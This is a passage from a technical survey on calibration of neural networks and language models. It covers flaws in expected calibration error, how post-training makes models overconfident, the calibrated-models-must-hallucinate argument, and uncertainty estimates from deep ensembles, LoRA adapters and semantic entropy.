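With ten equal bins, the two groups fall into separate bins (60–70% and 70–80%). Each has a gap of 18 percentage points, so the ECE is 18%. With five bins, both groups fall into the 60–80% bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. The ECE is then zero, because underconfidence on one group cancels overconfidence on the other. The model still has a serious fault, since it is more confident on the group it gets wrong more often, and its AUROC is only 0.38.

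Clarté and colleagues note that a classifier also has an ECE of zero if it ignores the input and always outputs the overall class frequencies, much as system A gave every answer 70%. The Brier score, however, is worse for the model in the table (0.232) than for system A (0.21).

Very small changes in confidence can affect the expected calibration error (ECE) as much as the number of bins can. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) considers a model that gives one group a confidence just under 50% and another group, with the opposite outcome, a confidence just over 50%. If the number of bins is even, the boundary at 50% separates the groups and the ECE is about 50%, but if it is odd, both groups fall in the middle bin and the ECE is about zero.

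Using many narrow bins reduces cancellation within each bin but adds noise. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, it will often get seven or nine right instead of eight. The average gap is about 10 percentage points, and because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance errors don't cancel across bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 predictions and 15 bins, and the ECE was consistently well above zero. The paper also used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for ten real networks. The chosen method was the best for only three of them, according to the paper's own more detailed estimate of the true error.

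ECE also measures calibration only for the top predicted class, although a doctor may care about the second most likely disease. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) applied histogram binning to an ImageNet classifier and cut its ECE from 6.7% to 1.5%. The error measured separately for each class fell only from 22.4% to 18.1%.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives:

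- Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of predictions, which avoids nearly empty bins. Roelofs and colleagues found them more accurate than equal-width bins for every binned measure they tested.
- ECE-sweep uses as many equal-mass bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. It picked the best recalibration method for seven of the ten networks.
- Debiased ECE estimates how much of each gap is due to chance and subtracts it.
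- Static calibration error covers the probabilities of all classes, and adaptive calibration error does the same with equal-mass bins.
- Kernel-based and logit-smoothed versions replace the bins with smooth averages.
- The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood need no bins, but they don't measure calibration alone.

Guo and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on the bins. Temperature scaling also reduced the ResNet's negative log-likelihood on the test images from 1.50 to 1.04. Its answers stayed the same, so the improvement must come from better probabilities. Small differences in ECE, such as that between 1.26% and 1.32% in the table, are much less reliable.

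### Newer image networks

Calibration didn't keep getting worse as networks grew. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use the convolutions (small sliding filters) of a ResNet, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they tended to be better calibrated on heavily altered images.

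More pretraining data didn't explain the difference. One ResNet-based model had an ECE of about 1.8% after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was responsible. They also found that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration, because noise inflates ECE less for more accurate models. They therefore also compared the model families using the Brier score and negative log-likelihood, with largely the same results.

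Hekler and colleagues later found that EVA and two other recent networks, ConvNeXt and BEiT, are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). Temperature scaling cut these ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, so most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration again came from the overall scale of its logits, which this time were too small. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, which is evidence against a general advantage for either architecture. Neither a network's size nor its age reliably predicts its calibration, so anyone who relies on its probabilities has to measure its calibration on the task at hand.

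### Temperature in generated text

Language models also have a temperature, but users mostly set it by hand to make the text more or less varied. For a classifier, Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising $T$ always spreads the probabilities more evenly. Raising $T$ does not always have this effect for text, because the temperature applies to each token separately.

In their example, a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 51% or B with probability 49%. The second is another near-even choice after A, but 99% certain after B. At $T=0.1$ the model picks A about 60% of the time, and the two-token text has an entropy of 1.55 bits. Raising the temperature to $T=1/3$ lowers the entropy slightly, to 1.53 bits, because the model now picks A only 53% of the time and so more often picks B, which leaves the second token almost fixed. The example shows that a result about a single softmax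 need not hold for a whole answer, but it is artificial and the effect is small. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real language models.

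## Are language models calibrated, and what does post-training change?

Pretrained language models are often well calibrated without any correction, and post-training often makes them overconfident. How far this holds depends on which probabilities one checks, because a language model has at least three kinds:

- **The next token.** Of all the tokens to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 20%, about 20% actually come next. The comparison is with what people write, which may be false.
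- **The letter of a multiple-choice answer.** The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" serve as the model's confidence in the four options.
- **The meaning of a free answer.** One compares the combined probability of all phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", with how often that answer is right.

### Early results on multiple choice

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They labelled the options with letters, so each answer was a single token and its probability wasn't split among different phrasings. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it improved when the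 prompt included a few solved examples. But models weren't noticeably better calibrated on tasks where they were more accurate.

The result depended heavily on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them with each other, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge that all of them are wrong.

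Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on an assistant made from the same models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different test sets. For a yes/no answer, this lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. RLHF had mostly made the logits too large, which was also the main fault of Guo and colleagues' image classifiers. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that a temperature can't correct.

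A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known evidence of how post-training affects calibration. On MMLU questions, the pretrained GPT-4 was almost perfectly calibrated, and the post-trained version was clearly less well calibrated. Post-training hardly changed GPT-4's average score on a separate set of multiple-choice exams (73.7% before, 74.0% after), so it seems to have affected the model's confidence much more than its knowledge.

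These results come from models that are several generations old, and developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. But the basic pattern still appears in newer open models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) finds that the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU and that its post-trained versions are significantly overconfident.

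### Why training on tokens can calibrate meanings

Pretraining scores a model only on the next token, so it isn't obvious why its probabilities over whole answers should be calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. Suppose that on some questions a model gives its favourite meaning a probability of 70%, but this meaning is right only 60% of the time. One could then multiply the probability of every string $z$ with that meaning by the same factor, and rescale so that everything still adds up to one:

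$$p'(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\cdot\begin{cases} e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ has the favourite meaning}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence in its most probable meaning, and $\tau$ sets the adjustment for each level of confidence. With $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$, the confidence falls from 70% to 60%, and the average loss on these questions falls by about 0.02 because the probabilities now match the frequencies.

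Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in the meanings it assigns the highest probability is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The proof works for any way of grouping strings, not just by meaning.

The rest of the argument is less rigorous. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that if a simple adjustment would lower the loss, the model will already have learned it in pretraining. But the adjustment isn't always simple. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probability of its first token. It can do this only if it can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with this ability could make the adjustment with a small extra circuit, but they don't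 prove that training would produce it.

The theory therefore predicts that models trained by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of given text, will be calibrated on questions where they can predict their own answers. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, should break calibration on hard problems, because the model often can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues also don't expect the theory to cover questions about common misconceptions, which don't resemble the pretraining text in the way the theory requires.

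### Testing the theory

The study included more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Qwen, Llama and Mistral. For each trivia or mathematics question, 50 answers were sampled from the model and grouped by meaning. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counted as right if that group's answer was right.

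Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were better calibrated on questions with lettered options. A small model can get few questions right and still be well calibrated if its answers vary more on the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

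Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In one comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, is a form of maximum likelihood training, while DPO uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

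Chain-of-thought made pretrained models underconfident on mathematics. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the same answer and the other 20 make different mistakes, the model's confidence in that answer is 60%. But on grade-school problems, a majority answer like this was almost always right.

The most direct test of the proposed mechanism used Qwen2.5 models on these grade-school problems. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to each model to predict the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models that could learn this easily were also better calibrated, as the theory predicts. This is a correlation on one dataset, so the mechanism has weaker support than the calibration pattern, which was itself tested on only four datasets.

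The theory also suggests why image classifiers behaved differently. Their developers often watch the error rate and keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise, as in Guo and colleagues' training run, whereas language-model developers watch the loss and stop before it rises.

### Likelihood and reward

A simple case shows why maximum likelihood and reward lead to different confidence. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions to which the answer is "yes" and questions to which it is "no", and 60% of them are "yes" questions. If it says "yes" with probability $p$, the two training goals are

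$$\text{loss} = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p), \qquad \text{expected reward} = 0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

The loss is smallest at $p = 0.6$, where the model is calibrated. The reward keeps rising until $p = 1$, where the model is right 60% of the time instead of 52% but is 100% confident. Reinforcement learning has therefore made it both more accurate and badly overconfident. In practice, the effect is weaker because developers stop training long before every probability reaches 0 or 1, and they often penalise drift from the starting model.

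*Know When You're Wrong* extends the argument to DPO, whose loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\text{probability of } y \text{ now}}{\text{probability of } y \text{ before training}}$$

The loss depends only on how far apart the two ratios are. It can be the same whether the preferred answer has a probability of 50% or 99%, so it doesn't train the model to match that probability to how often such answers are right.

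*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured the sharpening while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident on wrong answers as well. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so its confidence differed little between answers.

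### Do the training methods differ as predicted?

*Know When You're Wrong* trained copies of Qwen3-4B with three methods on the same data from seven tasks. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label or, for free-form answers, the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct. The table shows averages over the tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
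|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best. GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE, and only DPO made the AUROC worse, which mostly contradicts the abstract's claim that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability". The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so this experiment can't show what that first round did to it. It does show that supervised training can repair a sharpened model, at least when the training data include the same tasks and the same questions about whether an answer is correct.

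Supervised training made the model's confidence scores much more usable. On trivia questions, the system looked up extra information whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%.

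Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always help, however. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence scores before and after fine-tuning, for six models on translation, question answering and mathematics. The scores got worse at ranking outputs by quality in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). This doesn't refute the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which concerns calibration, not ranking. But developers can't assume that a confidence score that worked before fine-tuning will still work afterward. One reason is that confidence also rises when an output resembles the fine-tuning data, whatever its quality.

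For models that reason at length, calibration also depends on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways. In supervised training, the model learned from correct solutions by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for each right answer. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities at each step.

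The confidence score measured how strongly the probability was concentrated on a few tokens. Before the reasoning, the score was used to predict whether a majority vote over many of the model's attempts would solve the problem. After the reasoning, only the 10% of attempts with the highest average confidence were kept, and the vote was repeated among them.

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts voting | Accuracy, most confident 10% voting |
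|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence was misleading before it began reasoning and useful once it had finished. On-policy distillation reversed this pattern, and late in its solutions the distilled model was more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones. Of the three methods, supervised training gave the best confidence signal partway through a solution, for abandoning bad attempts early. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.9% when the model abandoned enough low-confidence attempts to cut the text it generated to 30% of the usual amount.

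The score with an AUROC of 0.320 still carries information, because reversing it would give 0.680, the best figure in the column. The score comes from the first token alone, so it may reflect how the model tends to open a solution more than how difficult the problem is for it. The benchmarks are also small, since each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

The studies also disagree about reinforcement learning. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO-style training makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* finds almost no change in AUROC, and Li and colleagues find that reinforcement learning gives the best separation after a full solution. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies use different models and definitions of confidence. All the results come from models with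 at most a few billion parameters. They suggest that reinforcement learning tends to push confidence upwards and that its effect on ranking varies, but they don't support the broader claim that it destroys calibration.

### Does one temperature still suffice?

A single temperature still works well if one fits it on the kind of question the model will face. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* on four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions, with temperatures fitted either on similar questions or on different data. The last column shows their method, CALM, also trained on different data.

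| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from different data | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8% | 2.2% | 25.1% | 10.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 2.9% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 27.4% | 8.2% |

For two of the four models, a temperature fitted on the wrong domain gave worse calibration than no correction. So T=2.5 worked on three test sets in 2022 either partly by luck or because RLHF at the time changed models only mildly.

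*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found the same problem in models trained to make decisions. It fitted a separate temperature for each type of question, but many of the temperatures for its trained Qwen models were below 1. These didn't always transfer to the test questions, so it reset them all to 1. Two Gemma 4 models without this training were overconfident, and temperature scaling raised their benchmark scores by 6.7 and 10.0 points.

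CALM fine-tunes the model's parameters to fit the training answers. It also gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset, which it adjusts to spread the model's predictions more evenly on unlabeled held-out inputs. CALM reduced the ECE on all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Temperature scaling does not lower accuracy. When similar questions were available for fitting, plain temperature scaling also had a lower ECE than CALM on every model, so CALM's advantage is limited to cases where the questions are not known in advance. On free-form answers to trivia questions, CALM lowered the average calibration error from 8.5% to 6.7%.

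Some other methods use the pretrained model, which is usually better calibrated, as a guide for correcting the post-trained one. Others change the reinforcement learning so that it also rewards accurate confidence.

None of Jin and colleagues' models was a reasoning model, and one temperature probably wouldn't be enough for those. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on competition-style problems, and one temperature can't correct both. Li and colleagues' distilled model was more confident at the end of its wrong solutions than at the end of its right ones. A temperature couldn't fix that either, because the scores are in the wrong order.

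### Must a calibrated model make false statements?

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala argue that a well-calibrated pretrained model is bound to state some falsehoods, even if its training data contain none. The argument is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. It has four steps:

1. Count how many of the facts in the training data appear exactly once. Suppose the share is 20%.
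2. If so many facts turned up only once, many similar ones must have failed to turn up at all. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, puts the share of unseen facts in new text at about 20% too.
3. A calibrated model produces text with the same frequencies as real text, so about 20% of its statements will also be ones it has never seen.
4. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true. If a birthday can fall on any of 365 days, 364 out of 365 such statements are false, so about 19.9% of everything the model states is false.

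In general, the bound has the form

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small error terms}$$

Kalai and Vempala also show that a much higher bound doesn't hold in general. They describe a calibrated program that repeats facts from the training data and sometimes invents an unseen one at random. Its rate of false statements is close to the share of facts seen once.

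The proof relies on the strong assumptions that true statements are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones and that every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. The second assumption fails whenever a model can infer a new fact. For example, a model can get "317 + 485 = 802" right without ever having seen it. A weaker version of the theorem allows the unseen statements' probabilities of being true to differ by a limited factor.

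*Innovation* (2026) examines how much the result depends on the further assumption that unseen facts are about equally common. Without it, the error term grows with the number $n$ of training documents, and the bound is uninformative once $n$ exceeds $|U|/K - 1$, where $|U|$ is the number of plausible unseen statements, at most $K$ of which are true. With a million unseen statements and at most 1,000 truths, that happens at 1,000 documents. With the assumption, the error in the same example stays around 0.1%, however large the training set is. The theorem is therefore informative for facts like birthdays, but may not be for facts that vary widely in popularity.

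Another objection is that "calibrated" in the theorem describes how often a model generates statements, not whether its confidence in an answer is accurate. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 has perfectly calibrated confidence, and it states a falsehood only if it then picks a date and presents it as the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) took a step towards this distinction by extending the Good–Turing argument to data in which some responses are abstentions such as "I don't know".

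The bound thus applies to a pretrained model that imitates text, and post-training can make the model stop imitating it. For example, a program that answers from a database of checked facts and otherwise writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, but the distribution of its output is very different from that of text people write.

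## What replaced deep ensembles when training several models cost too much?

To build a deep ensemble, researchers train several networks separately on the same task and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. This disagreement can show whether another model that fits the training data equally well would have answered differently, which a single model's probability can't. Deep ensembles worked well for small image classifiers, but almost nobody can afford to train several large language models just to compare them. To get disagreement more cheaply, researchers varied a small part of one model's parameters, sampled many answers from one unchanged model, or compared models that different companies had already trained.

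### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a short recipe:

1. Create several copies of a network, five by default, with different random starting parameters.
2. Train each copy on the full dataset, in its own random order, using a proper scoring rule such as the negative log-likelihood as the loss.
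3. Average the copies' predicted probabilities.

The different starting points lead to different final parameters, so the networks all fit the training data but can disagree on unusual inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained on slightly altered inputs, which helped on some datasets but wasn't essential. Older ensembles often trained each member on its own random resample of the data, but doing so here made results worse because each resample includes only about 63% of the distinct examples.

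On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, compared with 19.1% for an ensemble of five and 18.7% for an ensemble of ten. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79, so five networks gave most of the gain. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were given letters to classify. The larger the ensemble, the more evenly its average prediction tended to spread over the ten digits, which is appropriate for an image that shows none of them. But separately trained networks can still make the same mistake, and they agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

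### Disagreement and shared doubt

For an ensemble, the split of total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part has an exact form. Let $p_m$ be the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar p$ the average of all $M$ predictions. The entropy of the average is the average member entropy plus a measure of disagreement:

$$H[\bar p] \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \sum_k p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

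The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when a member's prediction equals the average and grows as the two move apart. The identity follows from splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two terms. Averaged over the members, the numerator terms give minus the average member entropy, and the denominator terms give the entropy of $\bar p$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the sum of the KL terms, without dividing by $M$, to find the inputs on which their networks disagreed most.

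The table shows this calculation for two pairs of models that answer a yes/no question. Entropies are calculated with natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Probability of "yes" | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Any score that uses only the average prediction treats the two pairs alike. But the first pair probably needs more training data, while the second may be predicting something as random as a fair coin flip. Zero disagreement doesn't prove that the uncertainty is aleatoric, because two models that failed to learn the pattern in the same way will also both predict 0.5.

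### Which methods held up under distribution shift?

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles of ten networks with the main alternatives of the time, including dropout at test time, which runs one network many times, disables a random part of it on each run, and averages the results. They trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, covering 16 kinds of damage at five strengths. The table gives the median ECE across these versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

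| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout at test time | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

All the methods got worse as the damage increased, but the ensemble held up best. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or heavy damage, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come merely from having more parameters. Dropout had a low ECE on ImageNet, but its median Brier score was 0.754, worse than the uncorrected network's 0.733 and the ensemble's 0.667.

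Ensembles weren't the best method on every dataset. Variational inference, which learns a range of values for each parameter instead of a single value, was the most robust method on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on larger problems such as ImageNet. On ad-click data, dropout's Brier score became better than the ensemble's once more than 60% of the category labels were randomly replaced. The ensemble was the best method on bacterial DNA sequences, some from unfamiliar classes, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

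### Why ensembles don't scale to language models

An ensemble of five models multiplies the training, the storage and the computation per prediction by five. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) report in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that LLaMA-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters, occupies 25 GB on disk and takes about six seconds to load onto a graphics processor. Five copies therefore need 125 GB, and pretraining five such models costs far more than storing them. The obvious way to save money is to pretrain one model and fine-tune several copies of it.

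Such copies may be too similar to be useful. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles of reward models, which predict which of two texts people will prefer. Each member started from the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, and each training example randomly counted either double or not at all for that member. Fine-tuning changed all the layers. If disagreement reveals what the models haven't learned, it should identify the examples most worth labelling. But when the researchers used the ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, training on them worked no better than training on a random selection.

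They then tested whether the ensemble's disagreement tracked its error. They trained one model on all the human judgements, treated its probabilities as the truth and measured how far the ensemble's predictions were from them. The rank correlation between disagreement and this error was at most 0.36. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so good calibration of the average doesn't guarantee that the split into two kinds of uncertainty is meaningful.

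Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same parameters. They conjecture that fine-tuning needs little data because the model stays close to its starting point, but that staying close also limits how much the copies can disagree. They therefore suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. Developers of language models have mostly continued to pretrain one large model.

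### Varying a small part of the model

Cheaper methods keep one base model and vary something small. The table compares them with a full ensemble, using the size of LLaMA-13b.

| Method | What varies | Storage | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fine-tuned copies | All parameters | 125 GB | Five runs |
| Dropout at test time | The random choice of inactive units | About 25 GB | One run per sample |
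| Five adapters | A small addition to the parameters | 25.15 GB | Five runs |
| Laplace approximation over one adapter | Parameters close to the finished adapter | About 25 GB, plus curvature estimates | One run, plus derivatives |
| Several output layers on one base | The last layer | Slightly over 25 GB | One run |

An adapter is a small correction that fine-tuning adds to a frozen model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a large parameter matrix $W$ becomes $W + \alpha BA$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, $B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns has 26.2 million entries. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they have only 81,920. Wang and colleagues report that an adapter for LLaMA-13b takes up 30 MB and loads in a tenth of a second. Each member of an adapter ensemble starts with a random $A$ and with $B$ set to zero, so it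 initially behaves exactly like the pretrained model.

On six sets of multiple-choice questions, ensembles of five adapters were usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. Dropout with five runs gave only a marginal improvement. The random order of the training examples contributed more to the ensemble's gains than the random starting values did, although researchers often find the reverse for networks trained from scratch. Forcing the adapters to stay close to the pretrained model's predictions could eliminate the gain from ensembling, as one would expect from Gleave and Irving's trade-off.

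Adapter ensembles can still be extremely overconfident. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the ensemble got 41% right and had an ECE of 40%. Its negative log-likelihood was 4.04, worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. The members had trained for 20 passes on only 411 questions, and were evidently overconfident in the same wrong answers. A strong penalty on the size of $B$ prevented such extreme overconfidence even in a single adapter, and combining the penalty with an ensemble gave the best likelihoods. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) used entropy measures from such ensembles to compare how difficult three sets of questions were for Mistral 7B.

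A Laplace approximation derives a range of plausible adapters from a single finished one. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes the procedure for language models:

1. Fine-tune one adapter as usual, and call its parameters $\hat\theta$.
2. Estimate the curvature $F$ of the loss around $\hat\theta$. If changing a parameter barely affects the loss, the data leave its value uncertain.
3. Treat the plausible parameters as a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta$ with covariance $\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ expresses a prior preference for small parameters.
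4. For a new input, use the derivatives $J$ of the logits with respect to the parameters to turn this into a Gaussian over logits, with covariance $J\Sigma J^{\top}$. Sample logits from it, apply the softmax to each sample and average the results.

No second training run is necessary, but representing the curvature in full would take too much memory. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a typical adapter for Llama2-7B has about 6 million parameters, so the full matrix $F$ would have 36 trillion entries. Both papers therefore impose a simpler structure on it.

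In principle, the method can assign different confidence to two questions with the same logit difference, which temperature scaling can't do because it applies one temperature to every question. Suppose two yes/no questions both get a logit difference of 3, which means 95% confidence. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.5 for the first question and 2 for the second, averaging leaves the first at about 95% and lowers the second to 87%. But the Gaussian includes only small departures from one adapter, so the method misses very different solutions that fit the data just as well.

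Varying only the output layer takes the least compute and memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) replaced ten separate reward models, which needed about 90 GB, with ten output heads on a shared base, which needed 9.34 GB and had only 20,480 trainable parameters. The heads all take the same activations as input, so if the base represents two different inputs identically, each head gives the same output for both. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ensembles of retrained last layers were much less accurate than adapter ensembles, for example 52% against 83% on commonsense questions.

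A small extra network can also replace the ensemble. Gleave and Irving mention hypermodels, which turn random noise into parameters for another network and so imitate a very large ensemble. Another kind of extra network directly predicts whether the main model's answer will be wrong, using the main model's activations. This takes almost no computation at test time, but it requires examples with known right and wrong answers.

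### Sampling the same model several times

The other main approach keeps the parameters fixed and varies only the random choice of tokens. Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question and takes the most common one, and that answer's share of the samples can be used as the confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues used this kind of share in their calibration tests. It is easy to compute for mathematics, where final numbers can be compared, but harder for answers written as sentences, which may express the same answer with few words in common.

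Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, having set ensembles aside because of the cost of training several models. A version that needs no access to token probabilities works as follows:

1. Sample $M$ answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Take each answer in turn and compare it with one member of every existing group. Put the two together if, given the question, each implies the other. Otherwise start a new group. A separate language model judges whether one answer implies another.
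3. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers in group $c$, and compute

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is $0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.80$ nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if they all had different meanings. If the seven correct answers were all worded differently, an entropy computed from the wording alone could be as high as 2.30, which would wrongly suggest that the model was guessing.

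When token probabilities are available, one can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting the answers. The original 2023 estimate averaged $-\ln p_c$ over the groups, which gives rare meanings as much weight as common ones and would yield 1.42 nats for the Canberra example. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability, as in the formula above.

### How well does semantic entropy predict errors?

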